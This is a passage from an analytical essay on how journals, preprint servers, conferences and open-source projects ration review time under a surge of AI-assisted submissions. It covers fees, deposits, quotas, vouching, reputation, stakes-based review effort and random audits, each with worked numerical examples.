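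Fees screen out weak papers only if reviewers can tell them from strong ones. If reviewers make more mistakes, so that weak authors succeed 10 percent of the time and strong authors 25 percent, weak authors can expect $200 from a submission and strong authors $500. A $100 fee then no longer deters weak authors, and the journal has to charge more than $198 to keep them out. If reviewers chose at random, any fee would deter everybody or nobody. In Bergstrom and Gross's model, extra submissions make reviews less accurate, so a journal that waits until it has too many submissions may need a higher fee than one that acts early.

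Authors also have to judge their own chances, and a weak author who overconfidently expects to succeed 30 percent of the time will pay. Fourie points out in *The Price of Submission* (2026) that a fee selects the authors who privately value the attempt most, and they may not have the best papers. The retired engineer who noticed the double-counted reservoir might not pay even $20 to tell the official, since the town would get all the benefit.

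### Waiting, resubmission and scope

Journals that charge nothing still impose a price if they take a long time to decide. In Fourie's model, authors try one journal at a time, and a rejected paper goes to the next journal down. Leaving out the direct cost of waiting, the value of trying a journal first is

δ × [C + p × (V − C)] − C,

where *p* is the chance of acceptance, *V* the value of publishing there, *C* the value of going straight to the next journal, and *δ* the share of value that survives the wait. The author submits if this is at least as large as the fee.

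Suppose *V* is $2,000, and *C* is $1,000 for a strong author and $200 for a weak one. If the journal decides instantly, trying it is worth $300 to the strong author and $36 to the weak one, so a $37 fee deters the weak author. To deter the weak author by delay alone, the journal would have to take long enough for publication to lose just over 15 percent of its value. That would cost the strong author about $200, which nobody would receive. According to Achim's summary, the economist Christopher Cotton showed in 2013 that fees and delays both screen authors by their prospects of acceptance and save referees' time.

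A fee at one journal may just send papers to other journals. Fourie calculates that if half of rejected authors try again after each rejection, up to a limit of five journals, a paper is submitted 1.94 times on average, compared with five times if all of them try again. A fee reduces referees' total work only if it persuades authors to give up sooner, try fewer journals or choose journals that ask for fewer reports.

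In Achim's model, weak researchers imitate strong ones by submitting broader projects. An editor can prevent this with a fee that rises with a project's scope. A flat fee would not work, because researchers pay it whichever project they submit. In the earlier example, the strong project's review was worth an extra $1,000 to a weak researcher, and AI had cut the cost of drafting 20 extra pages to $10. If that review is worth an extra $2,000 to a strong researcher, the editor can charge between $990 and $1,990 more for the broader project, and only the strong researcher will submit it. In Achim's illustration with two kinds of researcher, such fees work as well as if the editor could see each researcher's quality, provided that production is cheap enough. But to set the fees, the editor would need to know roughly what review is worth to each kind of researcher.

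Other models from 2026 directly address a surge of AI-assisted papers. According to Achim, Lopez-Lira and Seyfi show that well-chosen fees can prevent the surge from reducing welfare, and Atasu examines fees together with payments to reviewers and separate review tracks.

### Refunds and deposits

The effect of a fee depends on when authors pay it and whether they can get it back. If the journal in the first example charged its $100 only on acceptance, weak authors would pay $2 on average and would keep submitting. Refunding the fee when an editor rejects a paper without review seems fair because no referee has read it, though the refund can help weak authors more than strong ones. If editors reject 80 percent of weak papers and 10 percent of strong ones without review, weak authors pay $20 on average and strong authors $90. Fourie notes that a fee due later, whatever the outcome, deters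 the same authors as an upfront fee of equal value, as long as the journal can collect it. A later fee also helps authors who have no cash when they submit.

A deposit can reverse the effect of the refund, so that authors of bad work pay and authors of good work don't. Thede Loder, Marshall Van Alstyne and Rick Wash proposed this for email in 2006 and called it an *attention bond*. It works as follows:

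1. The recipient decides how much money a stranger must put at risk to reach them. Known correspondents are exempt.
2. The sender places that sum with a third party and sends the message.
3. The recipient reads the message and may claim the money. If they don't, the sender gets it back.

The sender knows what the message contains, so the bond moves some of the sorting from the recipient to the sender. Loder and colleagues argued that in some cases this could do more good than a perfect spam filter, which blocks every message the recipient would rather not get. If an advertiser gains $20 from a message that takes $5 worth of the recipient's time, the filter would block it. With a $10 bond that the recipient keeps, the message gets through and both are better off.

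Suppose the journal instead charged a $50 deposit and kept it for 80 percent of weak papers and 5 percent of strong ones. A weak paper would then cost its author $40 on average, slightly more than the $38 gained by submitting it. A strong paper would cost its author $2.50 on average, compared with $100 under the fee. The retired engineer might also risk a deposit if the official had a record of returning deposits for useful notes.

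A dishonest official could invite 1,000 consultants to send reports, keep every $50 deposit and read nothing. Consultants would learn to avoid that official, but this would take time, and a town with only one official would lose the good reports as well. Sending forfeited deposits to a charity would remove the temptation, but the official would then receive nothing for reading bad reports. It might work better to let the official keep a deposit only when a report has a fault that anyone can confirm, such as a citation to a survey that doesn't exist.

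### Journals and conferences that charge

Fourie used AI agents to collect the submission fees of 500 highly ranked economics journals in July 2026 and found that 113 charged one, with a median of $143. Thirty-four of the top 50 journals charged a fee, compared with one of the bottom 50. Among the 66 journals that Fourie could match to a list from 2019, 23 had raised their fee and one had lowered it, but only one had introduced a fee and two had dropped theirs. The surge in submissions had apparently not yet led many economics journals to start charging. *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap* (2026) reports that *California Management Review* started charging on 1 September 2026, after finding that its limits on submissions were not enough.

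The International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) introduced a $100 fee per submission for its 2026 meeting. IJCAI's *Primary Paper Initiative* (2025) waives the fee for any paper whose authors appear on no other submission. A sole author therefore pays nothing for one paper but $200 for two, because neither paper then qualifies for the waiver. A student's only paper also loses the waiver if the supervisor's name is on another submission.

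The German research centre DFKI (2026) reports that the meeting received 6,342 full submissions, including those to associated tracks such as demonstrations. *Conference Information* lists 5,404 for 2025. That would be a rise of 17 percent, while submissions to AAAI, another large AI conference, roughly doubled. These numbers don't show how much the fee contributed. The two IJCAI figures may not cover the same tracks, and IJCAI's *Important Dates* shows that the organisers also limited each author to eight submissions and required authors to be available as reviewers.

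### Paying referees

IJCAI promised to spend all the fee income on its reviewers. Under the *PPI Reviewer Benefits*, reviewers who take on extra work get free conference registration, and others get 50 or 25 percent off. The discounts are not transferable, so a reviewer who doesn't attend gets nothing. A review counts as good enough unless somebody raises serious concerns about it, so the benefits mostly reward punctuality and extra reviews.

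Fees on this scale can't pay referees much. Every IJCAI paper gets at least two reviews, so a $100 fee provides at most $50 for each. At a journal, as Fourie explains, the available payment per report is

fee ÷ average number of reports per submission.

If half of all submissions go to referees and each of those gets three reports, the average is 1.5 reports per submission, and the median fee of $143 provides about $95 per report. Economist Writing Every Day's *The actual AI problem in academic economics* says a report used to take between half a day and a day and a half. For eight-hour days, $95 is about $8 to $24 an hour.

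Modest payments can change what referees do. In an experiment published in 2014, the economists Raj Chetty, Emmanuel Saez and László Sándor divided 1,500 referees at the *Journal of Public Economics* into four groups. One group had six weeks to write a report, another had four weeks, and a third had four weeks and received $100 for meeting the deadline. The journal told the fourth group that it would publish how long they took.

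The shorter deadline made referees considerably faster, and the $100 payment made them faster still. The threat of publicity had a smaller effect, which was strongest among tenured professors. After the payments ended, the referees who had received them were no slower than the unpaid group with the same deadline, so the money does not seem to have damaged their sense of duty. None of these measures had much effect on how many people agreed to review or on the quality of their reports. The experiment is therefore good evidence that journals can get faster reviews by paying for them, but little evidence that small payments will attract many more reviewers.

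It also took place before referees could ask ChatGPT to write a report. Economist Writing Every Day estimates that doing so takes a referee less than an hour, so $95 would be a respectable wage for a review that may contain no independent judgment. Achim raises a related problem with letting researchers buy reviewers' time at a market price. In the model, such a market would ensure that cheaper production never reduces total surplus, but it would need contracts that specify how good a review must be, because paying by the hour or by the report doesn't reward care or thoroughness.

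### curl stops paying for bug reports

Removing a reward for submissions should discourage people who expect to fail, just as charging a fee should. The maintainers of curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet, tried this in 2026. They had offered a *bug bounty* for reports of security vulnerabilities in curl since April 2019. On the blog daniel.haxx.se, curl's founder Daniel Stenberg wrote that the programme had paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, or about $1,150 each.

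In earlier years, more than 15 percent of reports described a real vulnerability. In 2025 fewer than 5 percent did, and many of the rest were obviously AI-generated. At a 5 percent success rate, a sender could still expect to earn almost $60 per report, a good return on a few minutes with an AI model. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* quotes an estimate that a report can take a maintainer two to eight hours. At that rate, finding one real vulnerability among 20 reports would take 40 to 160 hours.

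Stenberg ended the rewards on 31 January 2026. Some people had suggested charging for reports instead. Stenberg replied that collecting money internationally and handling refunds and complaints would create more work, and that a charge would put off some people who had found real problems.

Reports fell sharply in February, when curl also moved them to a different website. They rose again after curl moved back in March, still without rewards. *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) describes reports arriving by April at about twice the 2025 rate, with junk no longer a problem. Between 15 and 16 percent of them described real vulnerabilities, at least three times the 2025 share, so curl was receiving at least six times as many reports of real vulnerabilities.

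The lack of a reward may have driven away people who sent junk for money. But AI models were also getting better at finding bugs, and maintainers of many other projects told Stenberg they had seen the same change. Ruby, Node and Rails had paid bounties throughout 2025 without a meaningful rise in reports, so money can't fully explain curl's earlier trouble either.

Good reports have since become a heavier burden than the junk was. In late October, Stenberg's weekly newsletter described several days on which about ten reports arrived. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) called the key maintainers strained and overloaded, and announced that curl would handle all but the most serious reports in public so that others could help. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg (2026) wrote that an Anthropic service that curl had asked to scan its code sent 45 claimed vulnerabilities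 in one email in November. The maintainers considered 36 "just bugs" and confirmed 11 percent as vulnerabilities.

A fee high enough to make that workload manageable would also have kept out reports that curl needed. Those reports benefit curl's users, who run perhaps 30 billion installations, and Stenberg has asked companies that rely on curl to pay for more developers. Charging those who benefit from review would pay for more of it without discouraging anyone from reporting a fault.

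### Who can afford to pay, and who collects

The same fee burdens some authors more than others. *The Price of Peer Review?* (Zachariah, 2025) supports efforts to relieve reviewers but objects to IJCAI's flat rate. Fourie cites research by Oldford, Fiset and Armenakyan, who found that submission fees leave less well-funded accounting and finance researchers with fewer journals to choose from. Many journals respond by offering waivers, including 88 in Fourie's census that offer them to authors in low-income countries.

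A discount may be better than a full waiver. If acceptance is worth $200 to an author in a poorer country, instead of $2,000, a strong author can expect to gain $60 from submitting, before the fee, and a weak one $4. A $100 fee would deter both, a $10 fee only the weak author, and a waiver neither. Journals can't observe what acceptance is worth to each person, so they would have to set discounts by country or career stage, and some strong authors would still find the fee too high.

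Authors can also abuse waivers, for example by adding a colleague in an eligible country who did none of the work. Under IJCAI's rule, a company could submit 50 papers for free by putting a different employee's name on each. IJCAI requires every author to register with an ORCID, a personal identifier for researchers, which makes it harder to invent authors but no harder to list real people who didn't contribute.

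Editors who keep submission fees may want more submissions, including hopeless ones. At $100 per submission, a journal that rejects 900 papers after a glance at each earns $90,000. A journal funded only by publication charges has a reason to accept too many papers, whereas a submission fee brings in the same amount whether the paper is accepted or rejected. Passing the fees to reviewers, as IJCAI promised, removes most of the editors' incentive to encourage weak submissions, but a dishonest journal could still take the fee and skip the review.

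Wealthy producers can afford submission fees. If a published paper would bring a company $50,000 in publicity, a submission with a 2 percent chance of acceptance is worth $1,000 to it, so a $100 fee won't stop it. A fee that covers the full $200 cost of a review would at least make the company pay for the time it takes up. But this helps only while the journal can find more competent reviewers to hire. If it can't, the fee lets the company get reviewed ahead of people who have better papers but less money.

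AI agents have no money of their own, so whoever runs them would have to pay any fee for their work. A company could charge each team's budget for the hours that senior engineers spend reviewing its agents' code. Teams would then have a reason to discard weak changes before asking for review, as the author with 100 drafts did. But the charge would also give them a reason to avoid review, so the company would have to block unreviewed changes from going into use.

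## Quotas, vouching and reputation

The town could also ration its official's time without charging anyone. It could limit how many reports each consultant may send, or accept a stranger's report only if someone it trusts vouches for the sender. The official could also use consultants' past reports to decide whose new ones to read. Under these rules, a wealthy producer can't simply pay for more attention, but the town gets no money towards a second official.

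### Choosing what to send

The author in the earlier example has 100 AI-written drafts, of which ten are strong. Submitting an unread draft is worth $96 on average, and a strong one $600. If a journal allows each author only two submissions, two unread drafts are worth $192 and two strong ones $1,200. The author has to read about 18 drafts on average to find two strong ones, so reading is worth up to $55 a draft. The $100 fee gave the author almost as much reason to check, but the journal then received all ten strong papers, whereas under the quota it receives two and the other eight have to wait.

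The public administration journal JPART allows an author at most three submissions per calendar year. In one of its worked examples, an author who has already submitted two papers may submit a third if the editors sent at least one of the first two to reviewers, whatever the reviewers decided. Authors therefore have a particular reason not to submit a paper that an editor would reject without review.

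A quota doesn't stop an author who has one weak paper. If 1,000 consultants each send one report to the same official, a limit of one report each doesn't reduce the number the official has to review. Quotas save reviewers a lot of time only where a few producers send much of the work.

### arXiv's limit of two papers a month

arXiv's leaders think a few authors do cause much of its trouble. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its editorial advisory council, said in a statement quoted by Gault (2026) that a relatively small proportion of authors were taking up a disproportionate share of moderators' time with low-quality papers. This could delay other authors' papers by days or weeks. arXiv has about 300 volunteer moderators, according to Cutts (2026), in *Publishing a paper a week is a bad thing, actually*, so September's submissions came to about 135 for each of them.

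Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has limited each person to two papers per calendar month and three active submissions at a time. 闻乐 (2026), writing for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, explains that the monthly limit covers all subjects combined. A rejected paper counts toward the limit because moderators have already spent time on it. A paper that its submitter deletes before arXiv announces it doesn't count. arXiv makes no exception for conference deadlines or authors with a backlog. Boboris calls the policy a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI.

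Submissions still rose by 4 percent in the first month, to October's record of 42,152. The cap may have helped anyway, since nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without it, and removing the worst ones could save more time than you would expect from the total. But 21,076 people could have submitted all 42,152 papers without anyone exceeding the limit.

The limit also applies only to the person who submits a paper, so a team of five can submit ten a month by taking turns. The blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to do something like this. Prolific authors interviewed by Times Higher Education said there were reasons for their high output. A researcher who finishes three sound papers a month and has no co-author to submit the third falls another paper behind every month. That researcher could merge two papers into one, but then moderators would have a longer paper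 to check.

### Co-authors and borrowed names

Many conferences count a paper against every coauthor's quota, which makes it harder for coauthors to take turns using their quotas. *Accept More, Reject Less* (2025) lists seven large AI conferences with limits ranging from seven to 25 papers per author. These conferences typically reject a paper if any of its authors is over the limit.

Suppose a conference limits each author to seven papers, and a professor submits ten, each with a different student who has no other submission. The conference has to reject at least three of the papers, so at least three students lose their only submission. Cao, Li and colleagues prove that once more than three authors are involved, a conference can't always enforce such a limit without hurting people who stayed within it. They warn that early-career researchers may suffer most.

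ICLR lets each author appear on at most 20 submissions to its 2027 conference, although its organisers find it hard to imagine contributing meaningfully to that many. They set the limit this high because they worried that a lower one, announced at short notice, would harm junior researchers who can't control how many papers their supervisor joins. Fewer than 0.2 percent of authors were on more than 20 submissions the year before, and none of them had more than 20 accepted.

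A second rule, which will probably affect more people, limits each author to one paper on which no author is qualified to review for the conference in return. About 20 percent of submissions to ICLR 2026 had no qualified author, and about 40 percent of those, or about 80 of every 1,000 submissions, came from authors who had submitted more than one such paper. If each of them had submitted only one, the conference would have received between 40 and 80 fewer papers per 1,000, depending on how many each had submitted.

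Authors can avoid the second rule by adding a qualified reviewer who did none of the work. The organisers acknowledge this risk and ask people to report such arrangements. The general cap limits the practice, but one reviewer could still be added to 20 papers this way.

### One person with many accounts

A producer can also get round a quota by opening several accounts. This is a particular problem on GitHub, the main website for open-source software, where anyone can propose a change to a project by opening a *pull request*.

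GitHub's *New repository settings for configuring pull request access* (2026), published on 13 February, announced settings that let maintainers turn off pull requests or accept them only from collaborators. Visual Studio Magazine's *GitHub extends contribution controls from PRs to issues* (2026) reports that in June GitHub added a limit on how many pull requests an outsider may have open at once, and then a setting that stops outsiders from reporting issues.

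A limit on open pull requests slows contributors down when maintainers are busy. With a limit of two, a contributor can send 14 a week if maintainers decide on each one within a day. If maintainers take a week, the contributor can send only two in that time, unless the contributor withdraws one to make room.

GitHub counts pull requests from AI agents towards the limit of the person running them, so someone with 200 agents can have no more pull requests open than someone with none. It also lets maintainers exempt people they trust. A company can apply per-person limits to its own agents more easily, because it knows who runs each one. If it set a quota for each agent instead, a team could double its allowance by running twice as many.

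Some maintainers have stopped accepting outside code. Steve Ruiz, the founder of the drawing tool tldraw, announced in January 2026 that the project would automatically close all outside pull requests until GitHub offered better controls. RedMonk, an analyst firm, quotes Ruiz's doubt that outsiders' code is worth having when writing code is now the easy part. Ruiz had been using an AI script to turn hasty notes into descriptions of problems. Some were wrong, and contributors gave them to their own AI tools, which wrote fixes for problems that didn't exist.

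### Vouching for strangers

Extra accounts are less useful if a new account can't submit anything until someone vouches for its owner. Mitchell Hashimoto introduced such a system for Ghostty, a program for typing commands to a computer. He had started in August 2025 by requiring contributors to disclose AI assistance. By late January 2026, the project let outsiders submit AI-generated contributions only for problems that maintainers had agreed to fix, and it permanently banned people whose AI-generated contributions were bad.

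Under Ghostty's vouching rules, a first-time contributor writes a short request explaining what they want to change and why. They must write it themselves, without AI. If a maintainer approves, the contributor may open pull requests. Software automatically closes pull requests from anyone without approval.

Suppose 100 strangers each want to change the code, a request for approval takes two minutes to read, and a change takes half an hour to review. Reviewing every change would take 50 hours. If maintainers read all the requests and review changes only from the 20 people they approve, they spend 13 hours and 20 minutes. They may still approve the wrong people, since an AI model can write a request that sounds personal. But they can later block anyone who abuses their trust, and that person would have to ask for approval again to return under a new name.

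Hashimoto (mitchellh) offers *Vouch* to other projects as an experimental system. Projects can share lists of people they trust, so a good contributor to one doesn't have to earn trust again at the next. But sharing also spreads mistakes. If each of ten projects has an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly approving a particular spammer, and they all accept one another's approvals, the spammer has about a 40 percent chance of getting into all ten.

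arXiv has used a similar rule since 21 January 2026. First-time submitters need an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their field, whereas previously an academic email address was enough. Submissions still reached a record in September, so the rule has evidently not stopped the growth, though it may have slowed it.

People who can endorse others may be tempted to sell endorsements. Suppose an endorser loses standing worth $1,000 whenever a website catches someone they endorsed submitting junk, and the website catches one spammer in ten. The endorser profits by selling an endorsement to a spammer for more than $100. A $10,000 penalty would raise that threshold to $1,000. But an honest endorser who saw even a 1 percent chance of that penalty would expect to lose $100 by endorsing a stranger, with nothing to gain. Heavier penalties therefore make endorsements harder to buy, but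 also harder for unknown authors to get honestly.

An institution can also vouch for a work. In autumn 2025, arXiv stopped accepting computer science review articles (overviews of existing research) and position papers (arguments for an opinion) unless they had already passed peer review. In a statement quoted by 404 Media, arXiv explained that generative AI had made papers without new results especially fast and easy to write. It had never officially accepted either type, but moderators had let some through at their discretion. The Decoder reports that ordinary research papers were exempt and that arXiv might extend the rule to other fields. The rule saves moderators time by relying on journals and conferences, which are also short of reviewers.

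### What a reputation is worth

Evaluators can use the results of checking someone's past work to decide how closely to check their next piece. Email providers could judge senders this way because they had many messages to assess, but a consultant may write only a few reports a year.

Suppose the official starts with no idea how reliable a consultant is. After *n* sound reports in a row, a standard estimate of the chance that the next will be sound is

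(n + 1) ÷ (n + 2).

In Kuhle's first example, readers stopped checking authors whose papers were at least 85 percent likely to be correct. A consultant would need five sound reports to reach that level, and the official would spend 20 hours checking them. Giving 1,000 consultants the chance to reach the 85 percent level would take 20,000 hours of checking, or about ten working years.

A good record can also become out of date. A consultant who earned it by spending 80 hours on each report may now spend one hour. A reputation earned before AI is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, unless the official knows that the consultant still checks the work as carefully as before.

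Reputation can also sway evaluators who have the work in front of them, as it did in the 2022 experiment by Huber and colleagues. The last row of the table applies those referees' recommendations to a journal that rejects a paper if either of two referees recommends rejection, assuming the referees judge independently.

| | Only the Nobel laureate named | No author named | Only the junior co-author named |
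|---|---|---|---|
| Referees who recommended rejection | 23% | 48% | 65% |
| Chance that the paper survives two referees | 59% | 27% | 12% |

The same paper would be almost five times as likely to survive review under the laureate's name as under the junior author's. Some of this may be sensible, because referees can't check everything and a distinguished author may be more likely to get the unchecked parts right. But a difference this large makes review a poor way for an unknown author to become known. Referees also treated the paper worse under the junior author's name than with no name, so a newcomer would do better to submit anonymously.

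ICLR hides authors' names from reviewers to keep the names from influencing reviews. It publishes the names after the decision, even if it rejects the paper, so authors still have a reputation to protect. The organisers argue that people who ask others to spend time on a paper should be willing to put their names to it.

arXiv also makes carelessness costly to authors. As 404 Media reports, authors face a one-year ban if a paper contains incontrovertible evidence that they didn't check a model's output, followed by restrictions on later submissions. Such evidence includes references that don't exist and instructions the model left in the text. According to CERN Courier (2026), the policy is a clarification of arXiv's existing rules. It gives authors good reason to remove obvious traces of AI, but perhaps less reason to look for a subtle mistake in the argument, which is much harder to prove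 careless.

### Who gets shut out

All these rules protect evaluators' time partly by putting people they don't know at a disadvantage. A newcomer may have nobody to ask for an endorsement and can't build a record until somebody reads their work.

arXiv's founder, Paul Ginsparg, has seen how AI brings in such people. Data & Society, a research institute, describes how Ginsparg's son asked a chatbot how to publicise a new theory of the universe. It wrote a complete paper, with figures and references, and explained how to submit it to arXiv. An endorsement rule would stop most people who follow such instructions, but it would also stop a self-taught author with a real discovery and no contacts.

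ICLR's data suggest that evaluators would lose some acceptable work by excluding outsiders completely. Of the ICLR 2026 submissions with no qualified reviewer among their authors, editors rejected a quarter without review. The rest had about half the acceptance rate of papers with an author on the programme committee. Since reviewers didn't see the authors' names, prejudice against unknown authors is unlikely to explain much of that gap. But if 30 percent of the committee members' papers were accepted, the outsiders' papers would still have accounted for about 22 acceptances per 1,000 submissions to the conference.

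The one-paper rule still lets those authors submit one paper. Most of the papers without a qualified reviewer came from people who had submitted only one, so the rule wouldn't have affected them. The organisers accept that it will hurt some good authors, including established researchers from other fields and junior researchers resubmitting a backlog of strong papers after poor reviews.

Defenders of these rules can reply that an overwhelmed evaluator doesn't read outsiders' work either. Suppose 1,000 strangers send the official reports, 50 of which are excellent, and the official has 40 hours, enough to read ten. If the official picks ten at random, each excellent report has a 1 percent chance of being read. The official could instead spend ten hours reading 200 randomly chosen one-page outlines, then use the remaining time to read seven full reports. If the outlines reveal which reports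 are excellent, the official can pick seven from about ten excellent ones, and each excellent report's chance of being read rises to 14 percent. If AI makes every outline look equally good, the chance falls to 0.7 percent, because reading the outlines takes a quarter of the official's time and doesn't help in choosing reports.

The reply therefore justifies a restriction only if it gives outsiders a better chance than they would have in the pile. A complete ban, like tldraw's, leaves them no chance, though it may still be reasonable for a project that has little use for their code. Quotas are usually easier on outsiders than vouching, since most newcomers have only one or two things to submit. Under a limit of one note a month, the retired engineer could still tell the official about the double-counted reservoir, but a vouching rule would require the engineer to find someone the official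 trusts first.

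## Setting review effort by stakes and doubt

Fees, quotas and vouching reduce the number of reports that reach the official, but they don't determine how long to spend on each one. Under the main alternative to the matching norm, the evaluator spends time where it prevents the most expected loss, regardless of how many hours the producer spent. Expected loss is the probability of a fault multiplied by the harm it would do.

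### Deriving the rule

Let *p* be the probability that a work contains a serious fault, and *K* the harm in dollars if the evaluator accepts a faulty work. A minute of review costs *t* dollars, and an evaluator who spends *r* minutes misses the fault with probability e^(−ar), where *a* measures how quickly review finds faults. If *a* is 0.05, each extra minute catches about 5 percent of the faults that earlier minutes missed, so the chance of missing a fault halves every 14 minutes.

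The evaluator wants to minimise the cost of review plus the expected loss from missed faults:

t × r + p × K × e^(−ar).

One more minute costs *t* and reduces the expected loss by about a × p × K × e^(−ar). Early minutes prevent more loss than later ones, so the evaluator should continue until the two amounts are equal. That gives

r = (1/a) × ln(a × p × K ÷ t).

If a × p × K is below *t*, even the first minute of review isn't worth spending, so the evaluator should accept the work without reading it.

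The table assumes that *a* is 0.05 and that a minute costs $2, which covers the reviewer's wage and the delay to other work.

| Chance of a fault | Harm if accepted | Best review time | Expected loss before review | Expected loss after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $10,000 | 64 minutes | $1,000 | $40 |
| 1% | $10,000 | 18 minutes | $100 | $40 |
| 0.2% | $10,000 | none | $20 | $20 |
| 0.2% | $100,000 | 32 minutes | $200 | $40 |

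If review is worthwhile, the evaluator stops when the remaining expected loss falls to t/a, which is $40 here. Making a fault ten times as likely or ten times as harmful adds 46 minutes of review.

### What production cost can still reveal

Review effort should depend on the stakes and on how much doubt there is about the work, not on how long the work took to produce. An AI agent's change to a town's chlorine software needs a long review even if it took seconds to write, because a fault could poison people. A retired engineer's five-minute note likewise deserves an hour of checking when a lot of money depends on it.

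The producer's effort matters only as evidence about *p*, the probability of a serious fault. Suppose the official has found serious faults in 10 percent of reports that took an hour and 1 percent of reports that took 80 hours. If a fault costs $10,000, the one-hour report should get 64 minutes of review and the 80-hour report 18 minutes. The proportional rule, which allots one hour of review for every 20 hours of production, would give them three minutes and four hours. So if effort is a sign of quality, the matching norm assigns most of the review time to the reports least likely to have serious faults.

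The norm makes more sense for evaluators who can reject a work unread, like the readers in Kuhle's model. The formula leaves that option out. Suppose a sound report is worth $1,000 to the town, and the official never rejects a sound one after reviewing it. If one report in ten is faulty, reviewing a report costs $169 on average, counting the official's time and missed faults, while rejecting it unread costs $900 in lost value. If nine in ten are faulty, reviewing costs $257 and rejecting costs $100. The official should reject a report unread if it is more than about 75 percent likely to be faulty. Low effort is therefore a good reason not to read something if it makes a fault that likely, but if a fault is less likely than that, low effort is a reason to read more closely.

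### How a backlog reduces checking

Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, derive the same formula and explain where *t* comes from. A minute spent reviewing one work delays every work waiting behind it, so each minute causes more total delay when the queue is long. In their model, halving reviewers' spare capacity quadruples the total delay each minute causes, if nothing else changes.

If a backlog raises *t* from $2 to $10, the official spends 32 minutes instead of 64 reviewing the report with a 10 percent chance of a fault, and doesn't review the one with a 1 percent chance. Each report the official reviews has an expected loss of $200 after review, compared with $40 when *t* was $2.

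Reviewers can check less even as more of the work becomes risky. In one of Bartolucci and Vivo's examples, risky drafts become more common while the total number of drafts stays the same. Reviewers are then busy 62 percent of the time instead of 50. They had been checking any draft with more than about an 11 percent chance of an error, but now they check only those above 33 percent. The numbers are illustrative, and the example assumes that an escaped error does only as much harm as a four-hour delay to one task. Reviewers would check more if errors did more harm.

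Skipping checks can also lengthen the queue, because some missed errors have to be repaired later. In another of their examples, a task takes an hour by hand. With AI it takes half an hour of review, but in 15 percent of cases an error escapes and takes over two hours to fix. The average task needs 51 minutes of human time. But if one task arrives every two hours, the average wait is 42 minutes, compared with 33 without AI, because the occasional long repair delays every task behind it. AI shortens the wait only when about three or more tasks arrive every four hours.

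Suppose an official who misses a fault in a pipe report must later spend ten hours repairing it. If the chance of a fault is 10 percent, the first minute of review saves three minutes of repairs on average. Even an official who cared only about clearing the backlog should review the report for 22 minutes. Bartolucci and Vivo keep the harm of a missed error fixed as reviewers' time becomes scarcer, so their formula probably cuts checking too far where reviewers do their own repairs. Where customers or another department do the repairs, reviewers may check too little because they don't see that work.

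A high *t* is also a reason to hire another official. If *t* is $10 a minute, an hour of the current official's time is worth $600 to the town, which could employ a second official for $50 an hour.

### Random audits

Reviewers who check only suspicious works never learn how many faults there are in the rest, so their estimates of *p* can become badly wrong. To find out, they have to check some works chosen at random, including ones that look safe.

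If 1 percent of works were faulty, the chance of drawing 300 sound ones in a row would be 0.99^300, or about 5 percent. So an evaluator who finds no faults in 300 checks can be fairly confident that the fault rate is below about 1 percent. Showing that it is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 checks with no faults. At four hours per check, 300 checks would take the official about seven months, and 30,000 would take 60 working years. Audits can therefore show that routine work is fairly reliable, but they can rarely show that disastrous faults are uncommon enough to ignore.

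These figures assume that every check finds any fault present. At the rate in the table, an 18-minute check finds only 60 percent of faults, so 300 clean checks put the limit near 1.7 percent. The results also go out of date when producers change how they work.

Audits can also make producers more careful. Suppose a consultant saves $50 by not checking a report and loses $1,000 if an audit reveals this. Skipping the check stops being profitable once the official audits 5 percent of reports, because 5 percent of $1,000 is $50. Auditing 50 of 1,000 reports takes 200 hours, compared with 4,000 hours to audit them all.

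The official must audit a much larger share of reports if an audit reveals only faults, not carelessness itself. Suppose 10 percent of unchecked reports and 1 percent of checked ones contain a fault. Even if the official audited every report, skipping the check would raise the risk of a penalty by only nine percentage points, so deterring carelessness would require auditing 56 percent of reports. A low audit rate therefore deters carelessness only where it leaves traces, such as invented citations. A larger penalty would reduce the number of audits needed, but it would also fall on careful consultants who make an honest mistake, and it would do little to deter someone who submits under a throwaway account.

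### When there are more claims than checks

Economists have worked out how best to use a few checks when producers know more about their own work than the evaluator does. In Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman's *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* (2014), several people want one prize, such as a grant, and each claims to be able to make good use of it. The organisation awarding it can check a claim at a cost but can't charge the applicants. Its best method works as follows:

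1. It chooses one applicant to favour, and a threshold.
2. If every other applicant's claimed value, minus the cost of checking it, is below the threshold, the favoured applicant wins and nobody is checked.
3. Otherwise, the organisation checks the applicant with the highest claim after checking costs, who wins if the claim is true.

Exaggerating never helps, because an exaggerated claim can win only if the organisation checks it. The method also avoids a check when no claim is high enough to justify one.

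An applicant is more likely to be the favoured one if they tend to be good, if their quality varies little, or if they are hard to check. In the model, nobody can choose how hard they are to check. In practice, a consultant could write an impenetrable report in the hope of winning without scrutiny, so the official shouldn't reward reports for being hard to check.

*Optimal allocations with capacity constrained verification* (Erlanson and Kleiner, 2024) covers a case closer to the official's, with several prizes but fewer checks than prizes. Suppose 100 consultants want 20 contracts, and the official has time to check ten claims. If the official gives the contracts to the 20 who make the highest claims and checks ten of them at random, a weak consultant who lies has a 50 percent chance of keeping a contract. A weak consultant who is honest gets nothing, so every weak consultant has a reason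 to lie.

Erlanson and Kleiner's solution is to award some prizes by lottery, so that weak applicants have something to lose by lying. If the official awards 11 contracts on claims and nine by lottery among the other 89 consultants, an honest weak consultant has about a 10 percent chance of getting one. A liar who gets one of the 11 contracts escapes the ten checks only 9 percent of the time, so honesty gives a slightly better chance. With 12 contracts awarded on claims, lying would again give the better chance. When losing the contract is the only penalty, the official can accept only slightly more claims than there is time to check.

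Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk (2017), in *Optimal Allocation with Ex-post Verification and Limited Penalties*, also find that random selection can be useful. When many people compete for one prize and a false claim brings only a limited penalty, the best method is to shortlist everyone above a threshold and some of those below it, then draw the winner at random from the shortlist.

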